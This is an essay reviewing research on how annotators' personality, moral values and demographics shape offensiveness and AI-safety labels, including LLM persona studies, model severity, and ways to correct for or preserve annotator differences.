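These four models were already small in 2025 and are well out of date by late 2026. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models (Mistral-Medium, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B) on 500 HateXplain posts. Their 21 personas were mostly demographic, such as "Female" or "Muslim", so the study doesn't directly repeat the Myers-Briggs experiment.

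GPT-OSS gave much the same labels whichever persona it had. Chance-corrected agreement between personas of the same kind, such as those for different religions, ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. Agreement among the German speakers whom Abercrombie and colleagues studied was only 0.29. These figures come from different texts and labels, but a group of GPT-OSS personas would probably look far more unanimous than a group of people. Qwen3's personas agreed less, with values from 0.52 to 0.66. Persona prompts therefore don't always exaggerate the differences between people, and some models understate them.

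Political views made the most difference. Mistral's personas agreed at only 0.57 when they differed in political views, compared with 0.83 or more for every other attribute. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented people, and then used the most extreme personas to classify harmful content. Accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they labelled content as harmful. Accuracy can stay similar despite this difference if one persona misses more harmful posts and another wrongly flags more harmless ones. Personas with different ideologies disagreed more in the larger models.

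All three models that Yang and colleagues tested labelled posts more severely than the dataset did, with or without a persona. With almost every persona, GPT-OSS marked more than half of the offensive but not hateful posts as hate speech. This severity helps to explain why the "male", "right-wing", "white" and "atheist" personas were among the most accurate. They flagged less, and almost anything that makes an overly severe model more lenient will bring its labels closer to the dataset's, whether or not it makes the model resemble real men or atheists.

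Fewer tests of large models have used the Big Five. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and three other models who was more to blame in 131 personal conflicts that people had described on Reddit. The models answered as 500 personas, each combining a personality trait with characteristics such as age, country and politics. Agreeable and open personas blamed the poster less, and conscientious ones blamed the poster more. The agreeable personas' leniency resembles that of agreeable people in performance appraisals. But the scale ran from blaming the poster to blaming the other people involved, so blaming one side less meant blaming the other more, which isn't the case with offensiveness labels.

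Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, found that prompting three models to be low in agreeableness made them choose stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions more often. For Llama-3.1-70B, the bias score rose from 1.5 to 6.4, on a scale where 100 means that every answer is stereotyped. But giving a prejudiced answer is different from judging whether someone else's text is prejudiced. A disagreeable persona might judge prejudiced text leniently because it shares the prejudice, or severely because it is quick to condemn.

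### How severe models are without a persona

A persona prompt shifts a language model's labels from its defaults. Sachdeva and Boudol measured these defaults by asking nine language models the Measuring Hate Speech project's ten questions about its 70 reference comments. They then used the Rasch model to place the language models on the severity scale derived from human answers.

All nine language models were more severe than the median human annotator. Sachdeva and Boudol use "severity" to mean reluctance to flag comments, so the table reverses the signs of their estimates. The last column converts each estimate into a probability, assuming an annotator with a severity of 0 would be equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers.

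| Model | Severity | Probability of the more hateful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27 | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.76 | 68% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.71 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.54 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.43 | 61% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 54% |

The models differ considerably in severity. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are about three times those of GPT-5.4. Across a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be less severe (correlation −0.52), and so closer to people. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that this could reflect better judgement, changes in training, or the spread of models that reason before answering.

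A single severity score hides some of the differences between models and people, as it does for human annotators. All nine models were more willing to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity would predict, but they were generally more reluctant to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 65% of people but only 22% of the models considered a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training leads models to apply the label "hate speech" whenever negative language appears near the name of a protected group, while they interpret the more extreme questions literally.

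The persona experiments on hate speech all used a general label of this kind, and models seem to be especially severe when applying such labels. A persona that appears lenient next to the same model's other personas could therefore still be more severe than people.

The order and grouping of questions also affect a model's labels. When Sachdeva and Boudol listed the ten questions in reverse, starting with genocide, GPT-OSS became more lenient, and its odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. Grok, MiniMax and Llama also changed significantly, but the five more capable models did not. Asking one question at a time raised MiniMax's severity from 0.40 to 1.03. In less capable models, then, a change of format with no psychological meaning can shift severity substantially, so persona studies need to show that a trait has a larger effect than such a change.

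### Whether personas label like the people they describe

Datasets that record annotators' demographics let researchers compare personas directly with people. Occhipinti and colleagues used one to test 23 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated three qualities, including offensiveness, for which 251 POPQUORN annotators supplied the human ratings. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of five ratings, then calculated how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the ratings of a particular group.

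Without a persona, the models best matched White and college-educated annotators. Models trained to follow instructions matched Black annotators less well than White annotators, by an amount equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability one step on the rating scale. Adding a demographic profile had little effect on average because it changed the match in opposite directions for different groups. Profiles tended to move these models, including the largest ones, closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Occhipinti and colleagues didn't find this asymmetry in versions of the models without instruction training, so that training may be a cause.

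In one example, a Reddit comment attacked politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two of the four women who rated it chose "not offensive at all", one the middle of the scale and one "very offensive". Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the upper half of the scale. Four people can't represent women in general, but the example illustrates how a model given a persona can attribute a single opinion to a group whose members disagree.

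Personas may be more useful for predicting averages. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each label as the sum of three parts:

label = average reaction to the text + shift due to demographics + individual remainder

A demographic profile usually leaves much of the variation in individual annotators' labels unexplained. Averaging many annotators' labels mostly cancels out this unexplained variation, which makes a small demographic shift easier to detect. When researchers prompted models without further training, adding a profile barely improved predictions of individual labels, raising accuracy from 0.587 to at most 0.589. But it reduced the squared error from 0.191 to about 0.13 when the models predicted the share of annotators who found a text offensive.

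Some of that improvement might occur even if the personas did not resemble any real annotators. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so the share of annotators it predicts will find the text offensive is close to 0 or 1. If 40% of annotators find a text offensive, a unanimous "no" has a squared error of 0.16. If the profiles lead the model to answer "yes" for a random fifth of the annotators, the error falls to 0.04. Accuracy in predicting the majority's label, which depends less on this effect, rose only from 0.673 to 0.690.

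### Cultural groups and divisive texts

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for annotators from different cultures. They divided countries into four groups by whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards survival or self-expression values. The models had to predict whether most annotators in each group would consider a text unsafe. The researchers trained two models on examples and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as people from each group.

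The models did better on DICES-990 and CREHate than a rule that calls every text unsafe. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups, they didn't consistently beat it. In two of the groups, every model did about as well as the rule or worse. All four models were fairly small, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

Predicting whether people will disagree about a comment may be easier than predicting how each group will label it. In a second test, Saakyan and colleagues trained models to distinguish 485 D3CODE comments that only one cultural group considered unsafe from 485 that every group considered safe. The better model, Gemma-3-4B, scored 0.72 on a measure that penalises both missed divisive comments and false alarms. This is a modest improvement over labelling every comment divisive, which would score about 0.67.

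Even a weak classifier could help a project decide which texts to send to a more varied group of annotators. A classifier that caught 72% of divisive comments and wrongly flagged 28% of the others would score 0.72 in this test. About 11% of D3CODE's comments are divisive by this definition, but roughly 25% of the comments it flagged would be. This assumes that it would flag plainly unsafe comments no more often than safe ones, which the test didn't establish.

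### What personas can reveal about annotators

Researchers sometimes check a persona by giving the model a questionnaire, and the answers usually change as intended. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised models' scores for authority and purity, and another lowered scores for every moral foundation. But a model can describe itself as agreeable without behaving that way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an agreeable persona, and the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply. If the models resembled agreeable people, they should also have given in more often to a user's contrary opinion, but the persona had little or no consistent effect on how often they did.

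The questionnaire scores may not measure traits. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models and found that response biases, rather than traits, drove the models' answers. MFQ-2 would be especially vulnerable to this problem because it has no reverse-scored statements.

A persona experiment can show that certain words in a prompt change a particular model's labels, which is useful to a developer choosing a prompt, but not that the corresponding trait has the same effect on people. The model's response depends on what its training has associated with the described personality, including stereotypes. Even if a persona shifts labels in the same direction as the human trait, the model may have learned a common belief about such people rather than how they actually judge offensive texts.

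Personas could still help researchers decide what to test on people. If agreeable and disagreeable personas differed mainly on ambiguous remarks with no obvious victim, researchers could show those remarks to annotators who had completed a Big Five questionnaire. For moral values, researchers could run a cheaper test using D3CODE. They could write a persona from each annotator's MFQ-2 scores and check whether it predicted that annotator's labels better than a persona based on another annotator from the same country. None of the persona studies described here compared models with human annotators in this way for moral values or the Big Five.

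## Effects on classifiers and on safety labels

An annotator's leniency affects other people only if it influences the finished system. Differences between annotators can shrink or grow when developers combine the labels, train a classifier on them, or choose the score above which it flags a text.

### From a pool of annotators to a classifier

Suppose a severe annotator has an 80% chance of calling a certain borderline text offensive, and a lenient one has a 30% chance. One project recruits from a severe pool, in which 80% of people are severe. A randomly chosen annotator from this pool calls the text offensive with probability

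0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

and at least two out of three do so with probability

0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 ≈ 0.78

Another project recruits from a lenient pool, in which only 20% of people are severe. The probability of an offensive label is then 0.40 with one annotator and about 0.35 with a majority vote of three. The same text would usually be labeled offensive in one dataset and not offensive in the other.

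Adding annotators doesn't help:

| Annotators per text | Majority says "offensive", severe pool | Majority says "offensive", lenient pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 2% |

Adding annotators removes the chance variation in who labels a text, but each project still draws them from the same mix of people as before. Majority voting then widens the gap between the projects, because a text that 70% of a pool would call offensive almost always gets that label. If the projects recorded the share of "offensive" votes instead, the shares would approach 70% and 40%.

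Training a classifier can widen the gap in the same way. Suppose each dataset contains thousands of texts like this one, with three annotators per text. In the severe pool's dataset, about 78% of these texts have the label "offensive". A classifier that can't distinguish between them will match the most labels by flagging all of them if it is trained on the severe pool's labels, and none of them if it is trained on the lenient pool's. If each project tests its classifier on labels from its own pool, neither test will reveal the skew.

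### The same calculation with a measured effect

Real differences in moral values have a much smaller effect than this. In D3CODE, an extra point on the care scale was associated with labels about 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4. Individual labels have a standard deviation of about 1.3. If two pools of annotators differed by a full point in average care, which would be a very large difference, their labels would differ by roughly a tenth of that standard deviation. If labels follow a bell curve and 50% of the lower-care pool rate a text above the cut-off for "offensive", about 54% of the higher-care pool will. A majority of three annotators would call the text offensive 50% of the time in the lower-care pool and 56% of the time in the higher-care pool.

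Further from the cut-off, the difference almost disappears. If 7% of the lower-care pool would call a text offensive, about 8% of the higher-care pool would, and a majority of three annotators from either pool would call it offensive between 1% and 2% of the time.

If a project had very many annotators and compared each text's average label with the cut-off, only texts within 0.14 points of the cut-off would change category. That would be 3.5% of texts if average labels were spread evenly from 0 to 4, and more in datasets that over-sample borderline texts. Few users of a comment filter would notice a change of this size, but it could reverse the ranking of two classifiers whose accuracy differs by one percentage point.

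Attitudes could produce an effect closer to the one in the invented example. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of −0.513 between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts. With a correlation of that size, if 50% of one pool called a borderline post offensive, only about 30% would do so in a pool whose racist beliefs were one standard deviation stronger. The true difference would be smaller, because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five posts, and single labels are noisier. Still, if a project recruits from one website or one political group, differences in attitudes could shift its labels about race far more than differences in care.

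### Perspective API

Perspective API, a Jigsaw service, scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. Davani and colleagues used it to score the D3CODE comments and measured how well the scores agreed with each annotator's labels. Agreement rose by 0.027 for each extra point in an annotator's care score (standard error 0.004). It was not significantly related to purity (−0.006, p = 0.108). The relation with care is statistically clear but small, since agreement would differ by only about 0.11 between annotators with the lowest and highest possible care scores.

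One explanation is that Perspective tends to give high scores, so severe annotators match it better than lenient ones. The regional results fit this. Perspective's scores correlated most strongly with the majority labels from Latin America and the Arab countries, the two most severe regions, and least with those from the Sinosphere and Oceania, the two most lenient. Davani and colleagues add that companies often recruit annotators in the Global South, which could bring a classifier closer to opinion there. This concerns them because they assume that the websites using Perspective's English model are mostly North American.

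Carelessness is another possible explanation, because people who answer at random would have fairly low care scores, and their labels would agree with anything else only by chance. The hidden tests should have removed most such annotators, but a few who remained could be enough to produce an effect of 0.027. Either way, the result doesn't show that the people who labelled Perspective's training data had high care scores, because Davani and colleagues measured only their own annotators.

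Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have used Perspective to label and filter training text and to grade language models, so any skew in its scores may persist in other systems.

### Stereotypes, labels and classifier errors

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) tried to connect annotators' views of social groups with a classifier's errors. They first asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. Ratings of intelligence measured perceived competence, and ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and violence measured perceived warmth. Participants then labelled 56 posts about these groups from the social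 network Gab, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed about.

Participants who rated a group one point higher on competence, on a scale from 1 to 8, marked about 3% more posts about that group as hate speech. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they used a Rasch model to estimate each participant's severity for each group. The effect is small. Going from the lowest competence rating to the highest would add about 23% to the number of hate labels, which is less than one extra post for someone who would otherwise mark three of the seven posts about a group.

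The researchers then analysed 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. They had no measure of these assistants' stereotypes, so they estimated stereotypes from how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence and warmth in a large body of English text. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups whose names were weakly associated with those words.

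In their majority labels, however, the assistants marked fewer posts as hateful when the group was associated with competence, which is the opposite of the survey result. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators don't regard such groups as typical targets of hate. But the posts also differ from group to group. If Gab users write more hateful posts about some groups than others, the labels will differ even if the annotators have no stereotypes.

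Finally, the researchers trained a classifier on the assistants' majority labels 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the posts, and counted its errors on the rest. The classifier made more errors, including both false alarms and missed hate speech, on posts about groups weakly associated with competence and warmth.

These errors are a poor measure of inherited prejudice. An "error" here is a prediction that differs from the assistants' majority label. If the assistants had shared a prejudice and the classifier had learned it perfectly, every prejudiced prediction would have counted as correct. A simpler explanation for the errors is that the classifier learned less well from labels the assistants disagreed about. The researchers also divided each group's errors by the number of posts that mentioned the group, so the classifier had more chances to miss hate speech about groups that attract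 more of it.

The researchers measured the survey participants' stereotypes directly, and the survey is fair evidence that views of a group affect labels. But these participants did not label any of the classifier's training data, so the paper does not test whether the same people's views lead to a classifier's errors.

### Traits in AI safety data

General leniency should matter less when annotators help train a chatbot by choosing the better of two answers than when they rate a single prompt or answer for harm. An annotator who finds everything slightly less harmful than other people do will judge both answers that way, so the difference between them will stay the same. Leniency can still determine the choice when one answer is more useful and the other is safer, because a severe annotator will give up more usefulness to avoid a risk.

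Few datasets of either kind seem to include personality or moral questionnaires for annotators, though datasets of chatbot conversations such as DICES and PRISM record demographics. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. In that study, 100 Americans rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate reply. A language model wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly dangerous, with most in between.

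Before rating the prompts, the annotators answered questionnaires about their moral foundations, general values and empathy, as well as four questions about imagination, which is part of openness. The survey did not measure agreeableness. Li and colleagues condensed 21 psychological scores into three broad factors, so their main analysis can't isolate the effect of care or purity.

These factors and ten demographic characteristics explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Annotators who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men and more educated or liberal annotators gave lower ones. Allowing the characteristics to interact raised this to 6.9%, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Li and colleagues point out that annotators' traits could not explain much of the variation, because most of it lies between prompts.

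Even the 2.3% may be due to chance. The model had a baseline for each prompt but not for each annotator, the same omission that created false demographic differences in POPQUORN. Among 100 people, 13 meaningless characteristics would on average account for about 13% of the differences between annotators. If those differences made up a sixth of all the variation in ratings, the meaningless characteristics would appear to explain about 2% of that variation. The 6.9% is no more reliable, because the software chose 24 predictors from the 13 characteristics and their 78 possible pairs.

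The annotators had individual standards, however. Given 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted their other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. The error was 25 points with the group's average ratings instead, and 23 with a written summary of the person's values that the model had inferred from their ratings. Past ratings contain useful information that a tailored description of someone's values leaves out, though some of it may reflect the person's mood, since all the ratings came from one session of about an hour.

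### Why inconsistency differs from leniency

Suppose most people would rate a prompt at 60. A lenient annotator might rate it 30 every time, while an inconsistent one might rate it 30, 60 or 90 on different days. A single rating of 30 could come from either annotator, but over many ratings the inconsistent annotator averages 60 and the lenient one stays at 30. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of inconsistency but not of leniency.

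Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers often treat inconsistent answers as real preferences. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one annotator rated a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. But the reactor prompts may not have been fully equivalent, since their average ratings were 80 and 65.

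The researchers also scored each PluriHarms annotator's inconsistency by comparing the spread of their ratings for prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with the spread for random prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

According to the paper's main text, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority classification between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix suggests the figure is about 11%. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

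Many of these changes probably come from the annotators' severity. The consistent annotators gave higher ratings, so the filter replaced a mixed pool with a severe one, much as in the invented example. This moves the standard for what counts as harmful, even if a developer thinks of it as removing noise.

The measure may also count careful judgement as inconsistency. PluriHarms contains mild and alarming prompts on similar subjects. An annotator who rates a question about gun laws at 10 and a request for help smuggling guns at 90 has a wide spread within one theme, and so counts as inconsistent. Someone who rates both prompts at 90 looks consistent and severe. Part of the correlation between consistency and severity could therefore come from how the researchers defined inconsistency.

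Ghafouri and colleagues found that neither demographics nor the three psychological factors significantly predicted which annotators were inconsistent. The study had 97 annotators, so it could have missed small effects, but its result does not support the idea that a personality or moral questionnaire could identify unreliable annotators in advance.

### What annotators count as unsafe

Annotators may also disagree because they are judging different things. In *Just a strange pic*, 637 annotators rated AI-generated pictures for harm and could explain their ratings in comments. GPT-4o classified the moral concerns in the 5,372 comments. Concerns about care and purity were each associated with 0.04 lower agreement. The other four moral foundations had no significant relation to agreement.

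This fits the idea that care and purity divide people, but the effects are small and their cause is unclear. Annotators commented on only about 17% of their ratings, and a third of annotators never commented. A shocking picture could also lead annotators both to disagree and to make such comments.

The comments reveal more about what the harm ratings measured. Some annotators found pictures disturbing because the software had drawn a distorted face. Others commented on the request that produced the picture, despite instructions to focus on the picture itself.

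Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer annotators' private rules without asking them for comments. They used 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, all labeled by the same 123 people. A language model identified the concepts in each conversation, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. The researchers then fitted rules that predicted one annotator's "unsafe" labels from combinations of these concepts. For example, a rule might classify a conversation as unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot responds kindly but changes the subject.

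As a test, the researchers had GPT-4o label texts about drugs and weapons, once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules reflected this difference.

Oesterling and colleagues then compared each human annotator's rules with rules inferred from expert labels. Some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others thought the chatbot should have refused or corrected the user instead of changing the subject, and some objected to follow-up questions that kept a harmful topic going. The annotators who judged the user's message misunderstood the task, but the others interpreted unclear instructions reasonably.

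Mistakes about the task could distort the results of a personality study. If less conscientious annotators mistakenly judged the user's message, they would give fewer "unsafe" labels and look lenient, even if they shared everyone else's views about harm.

The method's rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, so a lenient annotator appears as one with few rules. The method might therefore not distinguish a committed defender of free speech from someone who barely read the conversations. Different rules can also fit the same labels, so a rule doesn't prove how an annotator reasoned.

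The researchers also inferred rules for groups defined by age, gender, education and race, but not for groups defined by personality traits. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Labeling by majority vote would leave those objections out of the training data.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if another group of annotators would give the same ones, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, such as harm.

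Measured reliability depends on whether the annotators being compared come from the same pool. In the invented example, two separate sets of three annotators from the severe pool would give the borderline text the same majority label 66% of the time, and two sets of 25 would do so 97% of the time. A set from the severe pool and a set from the lenient pool would agree 42% of the time with three annotators each, but only 17% with 25. A project that compared labels only within its own pool would therefore see reliability improve as it added annotators, while its labels agreed less often with the other pool's.

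Using experts doesn't necessarily prevent disagreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

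The three psychiatrists also disagreed partly because some were consistently more severe than others. On a five-point scale, the average gap between two of them reached 1.69 points, about 12 times the difference associated with a one-point difference in care scores in D3CODE. In interviews, they described different clinical priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Jafari and colleagues conclude that adding annotators would not resolve such differences. A larger sample of psychiatrists would show how common each approach is, which a sample of three can't, but their average rating would still depend on the mix of approaches.

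Labels can also be reliable without being valid. If every annotator rated distorted faces as harmful, they would agree perfectly, but the labels would partly measure picture quality. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each annotator's ratings could stay consistent over time, so repeating the task would not reveal the difference.

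Evidence about annotators' traits can't establish that labels are valid either. If annotators with high care scores are more severe, they may notice harm that others miss, or they may see harm where there is none. To find out, researchers need evidence from outside the labels. For toxicity as Jigsaw defines it, they could test whose labels best predict when people leave a discussion. A similar test for whether a remark is degrading is harder to devise. In that case, choosing between severe and lenient annotators is partly a decision about which standard to apply, and better measurement alone can't settle it.

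## Correcting, recording or keeping annotators' differences

People who build datasets of offensiveness labels can treat leniency as a bias to remove or as a legitimate view to keep. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In *prescriptive* annotation, all annotators apply one written standard, whatever they think of it, while in *descriptive* annotation they give their own judgements, much as they would in a survey.

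The argument for one standard is consistency. Two people who post the same insult should receive the same treatment, and they may not if the outcome depends on who happened to label the training data. People can also read a written standard and object to it. Supporters of descriptive annotation reply that somebody has to write the standard, and that this person's values then count for more than any annotator's.

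Those who favour keeping annotators' differences argue that ordinary datasets already favour the majority and hide this bias. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, once researchers properly counted labels from outside the majority. Those who favour correcting the differences can answer that a filter still has to either flag a comment or leave it up, and that some disagreement is plain error. Röttger and colleagues concede that descriptive labels make it hard to tell errors from sincere beliefs.

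Correcting annotators' differences and keeping them are both sound approaches, so the choice should depend on what the dataset is for. A platform that enforces its own policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher comparing what different people find offensive needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to datasets that follow neither approach, whose labels mix several unstated standards.

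### Strict instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested how far instructions can suppress personal differences. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
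| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no measurable effect, which fits the small effect of the definition in D3CODE. The detailed guidelines left little room for differences in leniency, whatever their source. If two annotators disagree about 6% of the tweets, the shares they mark as hateful can't differ by more than 6 percentage points.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) proposes a more mechanical rule, under which a tweet is toxic only if it explicitly targets another person or group and contains aggression. Annotators score aggression by adding 1 point for a feature such as a slur or vulgar word and 0.5 for a feature that intensifies the aggression, such as irony or a rhetorical question. Two annotators who applied this rule to 400 tweets agreed on 92.5% of them (chance-corrected agreement of 0.75). Two who judged whether each tweet was toxic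 without the rule agreed on 76.5% (0.52).

Hou's comparison is weaker than the one by Röttger and colleagues. The two annotators who followed the rule were both linguistics students trained in it, while the other pair, a marketing student and a linguistics student, had no such training. Shared background and training could explain part of the difference.

Under this rule, a tweet that swears at nobody isn't toxic, which protects casual swearing and much African American English. But the rule also excludes attacks that only imply their target, as ironic ones often do. The earlier remark to the marathon runner, "Impressive, for a person your size", is hard to label. Counted as irony alone, it scores 0.5, which falls between Hou's levels of 0 (no aggression) and 1 (mild aggression). An annotator who also counts the assumption about large people as a "false construct" could reach 1 and call the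 comment toxic. Annotators therefore still use personal judgement when the rule is unclear. The rule can also be clear but wrong, in which case annotators who follow it will agree on the wrong label.

Detailed rules take a lot of work to write and a long time to learn. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, according to Röttger and colleagues. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they used for each label. This takes more time, but it would help distinguish an annotator who reads a rule leniently from one who overlooked it.

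Software may be able to apply rules that are explicit enough. When GPT-4 had the rule, its agreement with Hou's two trained annotators was 0.53 and 0.61. When it didn't, its agreement with the other two annotators, who also didn't have the rule, was 0.20 and 0.28. A project could then need fewer annotators, and the values of the people who wrote the rule would matter most.

### Subtracting severity

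Researchers who have estimated each annotator's severity from overlapping labels can correct for it afterwards, without a questionnaire. Suppose three lenient annotators, who each rate one point below average, all give a comment 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding a point to each label gives 2, the rating that average annotators would probably have chosen.

The Berkeley hatefulness scores include this correction. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, a later paper on the project, Kennedy and colleagues report that their best classifier's predictions correlated at 0.84 with the corrected scores. This result shows that software can learn the scores, but it doesn't show that the correction made them more accurate, because the classifier was trained to predict scores that were already corrected. Kennedy and colleagues also note that annotators can agree reliably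 on a biased assessment.

The method also uses almost a quarter of the labels to make annotators comparable, since six of each annotator's 26 comments came from the shared reference set. Paying 11,143 annotators $7 each cost about $78,000.

A more basic problem appears when an annotator is severe for a good reason. Suppose Dana labels 40 comments, and 10 of them contain a harmless-looking number that white supremacists use as a code. Dana recognises it and rates those comments 4, while everyone else rates them 0. On the other 30 she agrees with everybody. Her average is one point higher than other people's, so a simple correction subtracts one point from all her labels:

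| Comment | Labels from Dana and two others | Average | Labels after correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded threat | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary insult | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |

The correction moves the coded threat's label further from the right answer and makes the ordinary insult's label wrong, though everyone had agreed on it. Estimating Dana's severity separately for each kind of comment would fix the insult's label, but her severity for coded comments would then be +4, and subtracting it would leave 0. The more accurately the model describes how she differs from other people, the more of her view the correction removes.

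The arithmetic would be the same if Dana were imagining the code, so before subtracting anything, a project should look at where an annotator's unusual labels are concentrated and, if possible, ask the annotator about them.

### Choosing annotators by trait

Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that projects could use findings like theirs to select annotators who will agree with experts. They warn that selecting by demographics without evidence could add new biases, and also recommend recruiting diverse annotators.

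Their correlations imply a modest gain from keeping only the more agreeable half of a project's applicants. Average accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points in the first phase of their study and 6 in the second, assuming that agreeableness and accuracy both follow bell curves. The first-phase average would go from 64%, no better than labeling nothing as hateful, to about 67%. The project would have to give the questionnaire to twice as many people as it needed. The gain might come from carefulness instead of agreeableness.

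These annotators would be selected for agreeing with three of the paper's authors, who found only 50 hateful tweets among 14,000. Selecting them this way would also change the pool's political makeup. In the first phase, left-leaning annotators agreed with these three experts on 70% of tweets, right-leaning ones on 63% and centrists on 58%.

A project that wants to reproduce the experts' standard could test applicants on tweets the experts have already labelled. This measures agreement with the experts directly, and it is harder to fake than a personality questionnaire, because many applicants will describe themselves as kind and trusting once they know that such people get the work.

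Balancing annotators' traits avoids copying one group's standard, but it becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Dividing people into high and low scorers on the six moral foundations gives 64 combinations, and adding the Big Five gives 2,048. Three annotators per text can't cover them all. Researchers could balance one or two traits across the whole pool, but they would still have to decide which population it should represent. Hou points out that no research establishes how large or diverse a team must be to remove bias.

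### Recording traits and protecting the records

Recording annotators' traits leaves their labels unchanged and lets other researchers look for bias later. For *MFTCXplain*, five graduate students labelled 3,000 tweets in four languages and completed an unusually thorough survey. Besides MFQ-2 and the Big Five, the survey covered income, religion, sexual orientation, political ideology, approval of group hierarchies and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

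These records are useful for describing the team, which was more liberal, better educated and from richer households than average. Anyone planning to use the dataset in a conservative community would want to know this. But five people are too few to show that any trait affected the labels. Only the two Portuguese annotators labelled the same tweets, and any characteristic on which they differ could equally explain their disagreements. They also discussed their disagreements afterwards, which raised their agreement.

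A study needs about 190 annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between a trait and how severely annotators rate, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. If it has only five annotators, collecting more labels from them wouldn't help.

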